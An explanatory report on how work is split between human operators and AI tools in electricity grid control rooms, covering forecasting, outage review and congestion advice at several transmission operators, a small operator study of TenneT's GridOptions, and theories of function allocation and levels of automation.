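# Dividing Work Between Human Operators and AI in Power Grid Control

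## What happens in a grid control room, and what does it mean to allocate a function?

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a job people do, which parts machines do and which parts they share. In electricity supply, this decision arises chiefly in the control rooms of transmission system operators (TSOs), the companies that run high-voltage grids. A TSO carries power from power stations to regional networks, often across a whole country. The people who staff its control room day and night, called operators, already share the work with protective devices, control computers and simulation software. Grid companies are now considering how much of the work artificial intelligence (AI) should take on.

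### The work of a shift

Operators keep three quantities within limits: power flow, voltage and frequency. Too much power flowing through a line or transformer heats it, and a hot line sags towards the trees below and can short-circuit. Voltage that is too high ruins insulation, and voltage that is too low can collapse. Frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. The European Commission's 2017 regulation on system operation requires every transmission system operator to monitor all three in real time, along with its generation reserves.

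Large control rooms split this work between several people. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic control rooms, describes four roles. Balancing engineers look after frequency. Switching engineers change how the grid is connected, either for maintenance or after a disturbance. Power system analysts calculate how much the grid can safely carry, and an engineer on duty oversees the whole operation.

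Operators must keep the grid within its limits now and also maintain N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) gives an example from a training model. One of three parallel lines is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. Adding the two loads shows that if either line fails, the other will have to carry about 140% and will trip too, perhaps starting a cascade. The control-room software calculated 134.8%, because some of the power would take other routes. This situation is an example of congestion, in which a line or transformer carries, or would carry after a fault, more power than its limit allows.

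The software behind that second figure performs contingency analysis. It removes each element from a model of the grid in turn and recalculates the flows. For the western North American grid, one run can cover more than 9,000 losses. American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes, though most companies run one every five minutes, and the European regulation sets a maximum of 15 minutes between runs. The analysis can miss problems because it assumes that the grid settles safely after the fault and generally leaves out the further equipment that would trip as a result. When the calculation fails to converge on an answer, the operator has to treat the case as a possible voltage collapse and usually phones an engineer to find out whether the model is wrong.

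Once an operator knows a problem is real, they look for a remedial action, a step that relieves it. Anderson and colleagues sort these actions by cost. Operators first try free actions, such as switching a line or adjusting voltage equipment. If those fail, they pay power stations to change their output, or curtail wind and solar farms. They cut off customers only as a last resort. Experienced operators usually recognise a familiar pattern, pick one action, test it in their heads or in a simulator, and try another if it fails, rather than ranking all the options. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) likewise found that the search at RTE, the French TSO, was mostly manual and guided by experience.

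Each option also has a latest time at which the operator can choose it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call this the "last time to decide", which is the deadline for fixing the problem minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose a line must be relieved by six o'clock. If the remedy is a power station that takes two hours to start, the operator has to decide by four. If it is a switching step that takes five minutes, the operator can wait until 5:55, when the forecast will be better.

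Operators also check whether the grid can spare equipment that maintenance crews want to take out of service, and they restore supply after a failure. They reconnect lines in a careful order because a lightly loaded line raises voltage. A June 2022 storm in Ohio required both duties. Beforehand, the reliability coordinator, the regional body that supervises the grid companies, cancelled 22 planned outages to strengthen the grid. After the storm brought down lines, the control rooms deliberately cut 500 megawatts (MW) of demand to prevent a cascade, then ran repeated studies as they restored the system.

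### One fault, from milliseconds to the next day

At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck and short-circuited a 400-kilovolt line between Eaton Socon and Wymondley, north of London. Short circuits like this happen tens of times a year on the British grid without any loss of supply, according to Networks' trade press article *What can we learn from August 9th?*

Protection relays act first. They measure current and voltage, and open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. National Grid ESO, the company that ran the control room, reported that the relays cleared this fault in under 0.1 seconds; Watt-Logic, an energy consultant's blog, gives 70 milliseconds. Nobody can read an alarm in that time. About 20 seconds later the breakers closed again automatically, and the line returned to service because the lightning current had gone.

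On most days nothing more would have happened. This time the controls of the Hornsea offshore wind farm responded incorrectly to the dip in voltage and cut its output by 737 MW. The Little Barford gas power station lost output as well, and the combined loss made the grid's frequency fall. The next layer of automation, primary control, acts within the first few seconds of a change in frequency. PS-Wiki's *Primary Control* (2025) takes this definition from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards there. In primary control, power stations and batteries adjust their output without waiting for an instruction. The European regulation required the full response within 10 seconds in Great Britain and 30 seconds on the Continent.

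Primary control stops the fall in frequency but does not bring it back to normal. Restoring it takes minutes and involves people. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) describes this work as done partly by a control computer and partly by the dispatcher, who makes manual adjustments. In August 2019 the primary response was too small for the loss, and relays disconnected about 5% of demand to protect the rest. Operators then called up more generation, and the system was stable by 5:06 pm, 14 minutes after the lightning strike, according to Networks' *Report finds lightning strike played a part in blackout*. Local network companies had reconnected every customer by 5:37 pm.

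Suppose instead that the lightning had damaged the line. The breakers would have locked open, leaving the grid with one line fewer. The operators would have rerun the contingency analysis to find any further loss the weakened grid could not survive, relieved the resulting congestion and sent out a crew. Planners, who work a day or more ahead, would have accounted for the outage in the next day's studies and moved other maintenance around it.

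Machines act alone where people are too slow, and people take over as the time available grows. Under the European regulation, a grid is in its normal state if it would stay within limits after a fault and after the remedial actions available to the TSO. A grid can therefore be secure because of a switching step that nobody has taken yet. If an operator has to take that step, the grid's security depends partly on how many minutes the operator needs to notice, decide and act, so the boundary between machine and human work is not sharp.

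### Function, authority and responsibility

A function is a result the grid needs, such as keeping every line within its limit, whether a person or a machine produces it. A task is a piece of work that contributes to that result, such as reading the list of harmful contingencies or opening a breaker. A role is the set of tasks and duties attached to a post, such as switching engineer.

Functions, tasks and roles can change separately. Nordic TSOs long activated one kind of balancing reserve mainly by telephone, and Svensson describes their move to a system that activates it automatically. The function, matching generation to demand, stays the same, but the task of phoning disappears. The balancing engineer's role remains but shifts towards checking forecasts and taking over when the system fails, which is a different job and arguably harder to practise for.

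Allocating a function also means deciding who does the work, who has authority to decide, and who is responsible for the result. These can be different parties. In North America, an operator at the grid company typically works out a set of remedial actions and submits it to the reliability coordinator for approval. Where a switch has no remote control, a field crew drives out and turns a crank. In Europe, the regulation makes the TSO, a company, responsible for managing any breach of the limits. In automatic reclosing, the breaker does the work, but engineers made the decision months earlier when they chose the settings. Mussi and colleagues note that where several control centres face one problem, operating rules name a lead operator in advance.

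Marot and colleagues, who work on AI at RTE, argued in 2020 that operators must remain responsible for running the system even when an assistant proposes the actions. In their view, only people can reasonably provide the coordination, accountability and explanation that such a system needs. This is a design principle rather than an experimental result, and it assigns to the individual operator a responsibility that European law assigns to the company. The difference matters most when software does the work, because an operator may have formal authority over a recommendation but too little time or information to refuse it.

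### Awareness, workload and trust

Researchers judge an allocation partly by its effect on the grid and partly by its effect on the operator. They commonly use three measures for the effect on the operator.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening on the grid, what it means and what will happen next. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline, calls these levels perception, comprehension and projection, following the psychologist Mica Endsley. In the example of the parallel lines, an operator perceives that one line is out and that the others carry 70%, comprehends that there is no spare path, and projects an overload if either one fails. To measure awareness, researchers commonly pause a simulated shift, blank the screens and ask probe questions, such as which line is most heavily loaded or what will overload if a particular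 transformer trips. They then score the answers against the true state of the simulation. The pauses make this version of the method impractical on a live shift.

Workload is the demand that work places on a person's limited capacity. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Trust is the expectation that a tool will do its job when the outcome is uncertain. On trust scales, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "the system is dependable". Trust is an attitude, so it differs from reliance, which is what the operator does. For example, an operator with no time to check advice may follow it despite distrusting it. An operator can also do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, someone who has lost track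 of the grid may report a low workload.

### Why the division is open again

The division of work between operators and machines has changed before. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators once forecast demand, set the output of power stations and reconnected every tripped line by hand. Automation took over much of that work, but operators in most control rooms still carry out planned switching, study outages and handle emergencies themselves.

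Several pressures now affect the work that remains. Wind and solar output follows the weather, so flows change faster and are harder to predict. Margins are narrowing because new lines meet public opposition, while each new wind farm needs outages on the existing grid before it can connect. G-PST, an international consortium on power system transformation, describes a vicious circle in which congestion makes outages harder to arrange and so delays the work that would relieve it. In 2020 the RTE team expected operators to need 100 to 1,000 times as much data to keep their ability to anticipate, in rooms that already had dozens of screens. Transport and heating are switching to electricity, and data centres add large loads in single places. Data centres are also unusually sensitive to disruption. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a low-voltage disruption costs such customers thousands of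 dollars a minute.

The best direct evidence of how this feels on shift comes from Svensson's survey of 15 operators at Nordic TSOs, where the trading and settlement period was shrinking from 60 minutes to 15. Balancing engineers reported more monitoring, more stress and fewer reserves, and one thought that manual work could not continue at the new pace. Analysts had to learn new calculation methods, though some found that better tools made real-time monitoring easier. Switching engineers reported no change. With so few respondents, the pattern could be chance, but it suggests that the case for reallocating work is much stronger for some roles than for others.

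In a 2022 paper, Marot and colleagues, who are engineers at grid companies and research institutes, propose that operators become planners, much as airline pilots now set a course and let the autopilot follow it. They would first automate tedious tasks that add nothing to situation awareness, such as logging and reporting. They report no trial of this proposal.

What such a shift would involve depends on the kind of automation. A relay follows a fixed rule, and contingency analysis solves the same equations on every run, so an engineer can inspect the method and predict the result. With AI that learns from data, developers fit a model to past or simulated grid states, and its answer to a new state depends on how well those examples cover it. Good coverage is hard to achieve because a grid's layout changes whenever a line goes in or out of service. Anderson and colleagues wrote in August 2024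 that, for this reason, few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached control rooms. Large language models, which generate text, can summarise an event log or draft a procedure, but their content can be wrong even when the wording is fluent. The kinds can also be combined, for instance when a language model calls a conventional simulator for its numbers. For operators, the practical difference is how they check each kind. They can compare a relay's action with its settings, but a learned recommendation needs a new simulation of the grid, and a generated summary has to be read against the original log.

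## What do AI tools do in control rooms now, and how have operators fared with them?

AI tools at grid companies mostly make forecasts, check paperwork and look up documents. At TenneT, the Dutch TSO, one tool also proposes ways to relieve congestion. Operators still make the decisions about the live grid and carry them out. There is much less evidence on how well operators work with these tools. Most published figures are about how fast the software runs. The most detailed evaluation with operators, TenneT's, involved eight people.

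Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* summarises a 2026 panel at which Vikas Singhvi of EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, distinguished two uses of AI. In process automation, language models draft reports, plans and technical studies. In decision support, software identifies patterns and suggests actions. One operator may be the only person who can catch a mistaken switching suggestion before it affects the grid, whereas several more people will usually see a report on next month's maintenance before a mistake in it matters.

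### Forecasting in Texas

ERCOT, the company that runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, uses machine learning for forecasting. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, individually and in total. This matters because a battery that has run down by early evening cannot help when solar output disappears. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption.

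Both tools update every hour. They forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. Each averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. ERCOT's staff see the forecasts on an internal web page for analysing problems in the electricity market, so the tools are a step removed from the operator's desk. The tools only provide forecasts, and people decide how to act on them.

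The same document shows that a list of AI uses can overstate what is running. ERCOT lists the detection of faulty market prices as a current use, but it was still developing that tool in August 2025. Wrong input data cause most of the faulty prices. ERCOT's existing rule-based check is time-consuming, and some errors can stay hidden for more than six months. Early results suggested that the new tool would find the causes faster.

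Real-time advice to operators is further off. ERCOT lists it as a potential use. A language model would process measurements from across the grid and recommend emergency actions such as cutting demand. ERCOT also hopes machine learning could speed up the calculations that find the best secure output for each power station, which take so long that it has to limit how many situations it studies in real time. The obstacles it names include incomplete and scattered data, staff trained in power systems rather than machine learning, and security rules that restrict cloud computing.

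### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone further with language models. CAISO runs most of California's grid and is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Power stations and grid companies send it requests to take equipment out of service, and its staff must check each one. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work at CAISO, describe this job as repetitive and slow in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. They compare it to airport security because a single bad entry can cause trouble in real time.

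In 2025 CAISO began piloting a tool called Genie with OATI, the software company where Khuhro is a senior vice president. Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies which parts of the grid an outage would affect, and recommends next steps based on written procedures and similar past cases. Staff can also type questions, such as which maintenance could limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. The software retrieves relevant documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer with references. This makes the model less likely to invent an answer and lets staff check the answer against its sources. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say that the suggestions are advisory and that operators make the final decision.

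OATI spent several months preparing the pilot. It met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked and where they lost time, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. It then adapted the models to CAISO's past outages, operating procedures and internal dictionaries. The dictionaries matter because control rooms use many abbreviations. In Khuhro's example, an operator asks which outages affect "COI". A general chatbot may read this as "certificate of insurance", but in California it means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major link between the two states' grids.

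Accounts differ on whether Genie is still a pilot. CAISO described it as one in its review of 2025. Khuhro writes that it is now live in production, and attributes the details to a talk that CAISO's Gopinathan gave at the 2026 panel. CAISO's review of 2026 lists "artificial intelligence readiness" among its investments, which is too general to show whether Genie is in production. The tool may well have moved into daily use during 2026, but the explicit claim comes from the company that sells it.

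Khuhro reports that the western coordination area receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. By the same account, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers arrive. Looking up a procedure or a circuit diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. The system also monitors critical outages, alerts operators when conditions change, and gives them a new map of each area's spare generating capacity.

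The eight minutes is the computer's running time, while the 40 hours is people's working time. Khuhro does not say how many hours reviewers still spend, or what share of faulty requests Genie misses. If reviewers still read every request in full, the time saved may be small. If they read only the flagged ones, it could be large, but they would be unlikely to catch an error that Genie had missed. When someone at the panel asked how to test for missed events, the speakers recommended comparing the AI with established methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence, but this defence works only if people look at what the software did not flag.

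### Planning tools, alarms and live advice

PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, uses AI mainly outside the control room. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, describes HyperQ, a tool PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry project to review applications from power stations that want to connect to the grid. It checks, for example, whether a developer has shown that it controls the site. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says AI can also help with outage planning, forecasting and operator training, but does not report that PJM uses it for these yet. Khan also rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports a similar planning project in Texas, where ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working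 on machine learning for grid connections. Such tools affect operators only indirectly, by influencing what connects to the grid.

AI for alarm handling would matter more to operators on shift, but it is mostly at the research stage. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes eGridGPT, an assistant for operators that a US national laboratory is developing. It combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid and visual displays. It is intended to help make sense of alarm floods, which can reach 1,000 alarms an hour, automate outage studies, and reduce the number of screens operators must watch.

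The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working on a similar combination. PNNL researcher Alex Anderson told the 2026 panel that language models have broad knowledge of power systems but produce nonexistent data categories and sometimes fail to follow instructions. PNNL therefore has the model fetch grid data in a standard format and pass the calculations to conventional software. The design follows the steps an operator would take. The AI looks for overloads and voltage problems, identifies the transmission paths involved, checks what nearby generators can still do, and reruns the contingency analysis with its proposed remedy. The last step is useful because it tests the advice with a method operators already know. PNNL has tried a recommender for contingency analysis with only one pilot participant. A pilot that small can reveal a confusing screen, but it can't show how much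 the tool helps or harms operators in general.

*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time under a programme called the Genesis Mission. For now, American utilities use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) finds that uneven results and poor audit trails hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did. This is a serious obstacle in a control room, because the grid company has to explain its decisions after a disturbance.

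### Advice on congestion

Tools that advise on congestion come closest to the core of the operator's job. They look for ways to reroute power by changing how lines connect inside substations. Lines connect to a substation at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler can join two busbars. When an operator opens the coupler, the substation splits into two points and the power has to take different routes. This can relieve an overloaded line at no cost, but even a few substations can be configured in a great many ways, and a person can examine only a handful of them.

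NESO, the company that now runs Britain's grid, found that most TSOs still rely on human expertise and basic in-house models to choose the grid's layout. It also concluded that tools for optimising the layout remain in test environments or give only limited support in control rooms, and that a few TSOs are in the early stages of using machine learning. *InnOpTEM*, a German project with the TSO Amprion, tested several search methods in simulation and on grid data from 2022 and 2025. The results suggested that better switching could reduce redispatch, the costly practice of changing power stations' output. Operators would still have to check each proposed layout extensively, for instance to make sure that it could withstand a busbar fault and would not push power into the lower-voltage grid.

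TenneT has moved beyond testing and now has one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a TSO's control room. The tool, GridOptions, analyses the grid and proposes actions, but the operator chooses which to take and carries them out. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Land there is fairly cheap, so many developers want to build solar parks, but the lines have little spare capacity for their output.

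### How GridOptions finds its options

The process starts the evening before, when GridOptions takes TenneT's model of the grid and the forecasts of generation and demand for each period of the next day. It then calculates the power flows and runs a contingency analysis for every permitted layout of the nine substations. To keep this manageable, it uses a simplified calculation, allows no more than three open couplers at once, and discards any layout in which a single fault would cut off part of the grid.

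Next, GridOptions keeps the layouts that stay within the security limits, giving priority to those that do so for many hours in a row. The developers call this step "Tetris selection". It starts with the layout that covers the longest stretch of the day, then looks for others to cover the hours with the fewest options. Layouts that work for longer are more useful to operators because every change means more switching.

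GridOptions then combines the layouts into strategies. A strategy is a plan for the whole day that specifies which layout the grid should have at each time. The software scores each step of a plan by adding up five costs, each multiplied by a weight:

- how heavily the lines are loaded with the grid intact
- how heavily they would be loaded after a fault
- whether the layout changes at that time
- how many couplers are open
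- how much switching the change requires

GridOptions finds the plan with the lowest total score by treating the day as a map and searching for the shortest path across it. Suppose that keeping the present layout for an hour would leave a line at 95% of its limit, while one change would bring it down to 80%. With a weight of 0.9 on loading and 0.1 on changes, keeping the layout scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and changing it scores 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82, so the change is better. With weights of 0.5 each, keeping the layout scores 0.475 and changing it scores 0.90, so the present layout is better. No set of weights is correct, because weights express how much an operator would give up on one goal to gain on another. GridOptions therefore draws many sets at random and finds the best plans for each.

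This produces far more plans than anyone could read, so the software groups them by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, including the best on each objective and the best on average. Choosing from every group avoids giving the operator many versions of the same plan. About 20 to 30 plans remain for the day, and the software recalculates them in full with the simulator that TenneT already uses in its operations.

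The operator sees the results in a table. For each hour, it shows the heaviest loading with the grid intact and after a fault, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark the hours when loading exceeds a warning threshold. In one published example, the default plan keeps every coupler closed and leaves many hours overloaded. An alternative, which switches two substations in the morning, clears all but one of those hours. The operator can therefore weigh the hours cleared against the extra switching and the remaining overload. The operator, not the software, then chooses a plan, or none, and arranges the switching.

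In the tool's first deployment, TenneT used it each evening only to calculate how a fixed shortlist of plans would perform the next day. To make the list, TenneT ran the full search separately on many past days, discussed the results with operators, and picked the best plans. It updated the list about once a month. Running the full search every evening would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans every day before they could safely use them. The shortlist limited the tool's ability to find new solutions, but it meant operators knew the plans in advance.

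According to its developers, the first version of GridOptions also contains no machine learning. It searches through calculated power flows, and the developers mention machine learning only as a way to make later versions faster. They count this kind of optimisation as AI. For an operator, though, it is closer to the familiar contingency analysis than to a model that has learned from examples, so experience with GridOptions may be a poor guide to how operators would respond to a learned model's advice.

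Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but give no figures. Both results describe the plans on paper, and don't show how often operators chose those plans or what happened when they did.

### How TenneT's operators fared

The evidence on operators comes from a later study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), which tested the tool with its entire user group of eight senior operators. By then the tool looked for congestion up to 24 hours ahead. Researchers met the operators one at a time in the control room. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for TenneT, which developed the tool.

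All eight operators filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and then worked through 11 small on-screen tasks. For each task, the researchers recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed. No operator failed a task. Four completed everything without difficulty, two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. The average task success score was 90 out of 100.

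Three of the eight operators came back for a further session. The researchers chose two who had done especially well on the tasks and, as a check, one who had done less well. They recorded these operators doing a few broader tasks in their own way. The operators then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and the tool's usability on a standard scale.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
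|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Reported workload | 0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |

The task score shows that the operators could navigate the tool and read its tables. It does not measure whether they chose good remedial actions, because each task tested only whether the operator took the steps already known to be correct. The study covered all eight of the tool's users at TenneT at the time, but they could differ a good deal from junior operators or from operators at another TSO.

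The workload score needs more caution. It was zero, but it came from three people, two of them picked for their skill with the tool, so it is weak evidence of how demanding the tool would be on a busy night. Viebahn and colleagues suggest that a more stressful situation could change the result. They also offer the scores as a baseline for later versions, but a workload score that starts at zero can't show an improvement.

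The operators' trust was moderate. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but were positive about what AI could do for their work. They disagreed about how much they needed to know about how the tool reached its results. Despite this caution, they used it competently. A higher trust score is not necessarily better, because the right amount of trust depends on how often the tool is wrong.

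The researchers had mapped out 20 steps that they expected an operator to follow, from deciding to study the next day's congestion to reading the exact switching actions on a substation drawing. In the recordings, the three operators departed from this sequence only by sometimes skipping the drawing, because they already knew which switches the plan involved. One would hope that experienced operators know familiar plans this well, but the drawing is also the last point at which they would notice that a plan differed from the one they remembered.

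Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no session included a case in which the tool's options were poor, so the study cannot show whether operators would recognise and reject bad advice. TenneT offers several options, with evidence for and against each, partly to keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little, but nobody tested whether this works.

Some of the options could well be poor. Writing about the first version, the developers said that day-ahead data usually contain errors, for example from a wrong weather forecast, and that someone should check the plans again with live measurements. That version also did not optimise for voltage or for the grid's stability in the seconds after a fault. A plan could look good in the table but be unsuitable for a reason the table did not show, and the operator would have to know to look for it.

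The tool also still gives only one-way advice, presenting options for the operator to choose from. The developers eventually want an assistant like the one Marot and colleagues proposed at RTE in 2020, which would exchange information with the operator in both directions and bring the control room's separate tools together. The operators' ratings suggest that integration needs work. They gave GridOptions high marks on almost every positive item of the usability scale, but only 3 to 4 out of 5 for how well integrated it was.

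Other research with operators does little to fill the gaps. Svensson surveyed 15 Nordic operators about how faster markets and new calculation methods had changed their work, so the results cannot isolate the effect of an AI tool.

The TenneT evaluation did not compare operators alone, the software alone and the two together on the same task. TenneT could make this comparison using past days when the grid was congested. One group of operators would plan the day with their usual tools and another with GridOptions, while the software's highest-scoring plan would represent the AI alone. The researchers could then test each plan against what happened that day and count the overloads, the switching actions and the minutes each operator spent. If they included some days when the forecast was badly wrong, they would also learn whether operators notice when the tool's advice no longer fits the grid.

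## Can the work be divided by comparing what people and machines do best?

The simplest way to allocate functions is to compare abilities and give each function to whichever side performs it better. The answer is obvious for some functions, such as clearing a short circuit, which only a relay can do fast enough. Comparison helps much less with congestion, because people and software can each do most of the steps. It also treats functions one at a time, whereas an operator has to do all the functions left to people as a single job.

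### Fitts's list

The best-known comparison is in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote for the American board planning future air traffic control. It lists six things that people did better and five that machines did better.

| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
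| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Deductive reasoning applies known rules to a case, as contingency analysis does with the power flow equations. Inductive reasoning forms a rule from many cases, as when an operator notices that a certain line tends to overload on sunny Sundays.

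Fitts cautioned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and machines have since overtaken people in many of the abilities his list credited to people. When de Winter and Hancock (2015) repeated the comparison in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, survey respondents rated machines higher on detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion, but Sheridan, who gives an engineer's view of the same history in *Automation as alien*, also calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers now clearly exceed people on many of its entries.

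AI can now do more of what Fitts listed as human strengths. Fitts reported that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning does this by forming rules from examples. Fitts illustrated human flexibility by asking readers to consider how many ways the paragraph they were reading could be written. A language model can now produce as many versions as a user requests. CAISO's outage tool, Genie, retrieves relevant past cases from a large store.

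Judgement is harder to score. Fitts described it as drawing on similar experiences to deal with a new emergency. AI can now do much of this too. Where an operator still judges better, the reason may be better information rather than greater ability. For example, a field crew may have just told the operator, but not the software, that a breaker is sticking. The operator loses that advantage once someone gives the software the same information.

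The machine column in Fitts's list has also become less reliable. It describes a relay or a contingency analysis, which does the same thing every time, but not a language model like PNNL's, which relies on conventional software for its calculations. That model is closer to Fitts's description of a person than to his description of a machine. Designers therefore need to specify which kind of machine they are comparing with people.

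The list also has only two columns, one for people and one for machines, but some functions need neither a person nor a controller. In a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reactor cooled by naturally circulating water. On a grid, the heavy spinning rotors of power stations slow a fall in frequency before any control system reacts, and a new line can remove congestion that would otherwise need managing every day.

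Jordan, an early critic, raised a more basic objection in 1963, arguing that the comparison defeats itself. Comparing a person with a machine requires describing the task in a machine's terms, and engineers can usually automate a task they can describe that well. By then Fitts, too, had called the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

The list's logic still survives. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 sources and found that few cited the list, but nearly all of those that discussed keeping people involved left decisions to people and routine work to machines. Their explanation is that machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgement, a reason that weakens each time AI improves. Accountability is another reason to leave a decision with a person, and better software does not remove it, so a grid company should know which reason it is relying on.

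### Stages and levels

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a more detailed way to describe the split. They divided a task into four stages of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For the levels, they used a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank had introduced in 1978:

1. The computer gives no help.
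2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

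The scale fits choosing and acting best. For gathering and analysing information, it is usually enough to call the automation low or high.

The stages matter because "partly automated" can describe very different jobs. Suppose a forecast shows that if one line failed at six o'clock, a neighbouring line would carry 115% of its limit. A control room could have either of two tools for handling this overload.

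| Stage | Screening tool | Approval tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects forecasts and measurements | Software collects forecasts and measurements |
| Analysing it | Software finds the overload | Software finds the overload |
| Choosing an action | Operator searches for a remedy and tests it | Software proposes one remedy, and the operator approves or refuses it |
| Carrying it out | Operator sends the switching commands | Software sends the switching commands |

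With the screening tool, the operator still does the most skilled part of the work, and the likely errors are running out of time and missing a cheaper remedy. With the approval tool, the operator may need only a minute but has to judge a solution the tool worked out, and the likely error is approving a bad one. The operator also gets less practice at finding remedies, so the two jobs call for different training. TenneT's GridOptions offers the operator a short list of plans, which puts it between the two tools, at roughly level 3.

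Researchers combine stage and level into a degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more at each stage and when its work reaches a later stage. The approval tool clearly has a higher degree than the screening tool. Other pairs are harder to rank. For example, a program might do no analysis but carry out all twelve switching steps in order once the operator has chosen a plan. It reaches a later stage than the screening tool but does less at the earlier ones, so ranking the two requires deciding how much each stage counts.

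Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to judge a proposed split first by its consequences for people, such as workload, situation awareness and loss of skill, and then by the software's reliability and how much harm its mistakes could do. They did not claim that one level of automation was always right. Later papers tend to favour the middle levels. Dickerson and colleagues found overwhelming support for level 5, at which the software acts once the operator approves, and level 6, at which it acts unless the operator objects in time. Agreement among papers is weaker evidence than an experiment in a control room, and level 6 looks risky on a busy night, when an operator who is on the phone might miss the chance to object.

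### Does a machine simply take a person's place?

Critics say the whole approach starts from a mistake. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research on people working with AI, reports two objections to scales that rank levels of automation. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that these scales treat people and machines as interchangeable parts, and Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013 that the scales suggest a fixed division of work.

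Dekker and Woods argued that automating a task changes the work around it. GridOptions, for example, takes over the search for switching plans, but it has also created new work. TenneT's staff had to keep the shortlist of plans up to date, and operators have to learn the plans, choose between them and notice when the forecast behind them has gone wrong. If a plan affects a neighbouring area, someone also has to tell the people who run that area. A comparison of how well people and software search for plans leaves out all of this work. Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should ask how to make automation work well with people, as a good team member would, instead of asking who does what.

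Bradshaw's objection is easiest to see when time is short. An operator with two hours to decide can ask a tool for several options, change one and test it again. With five minutes left, the same operator may only be able to accept or reject the first suggestion. The division of work has changed even though the tool is the same, so a single level number in the tool's specification would describe only one of these situations.

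Kaber and Endsley both replied to the critics in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they argued that level scales give a precise meaning to vague words such as "semi-autonomous" and let researchers link a design to its effects on awareness, workload and performance. They also argued that a system can move between levels as conditions change, and that designers cannot avoid the decisions the scales describe. The National Academies say that these replies refute the critics, but their chapter draws heavily on Endsley's research.

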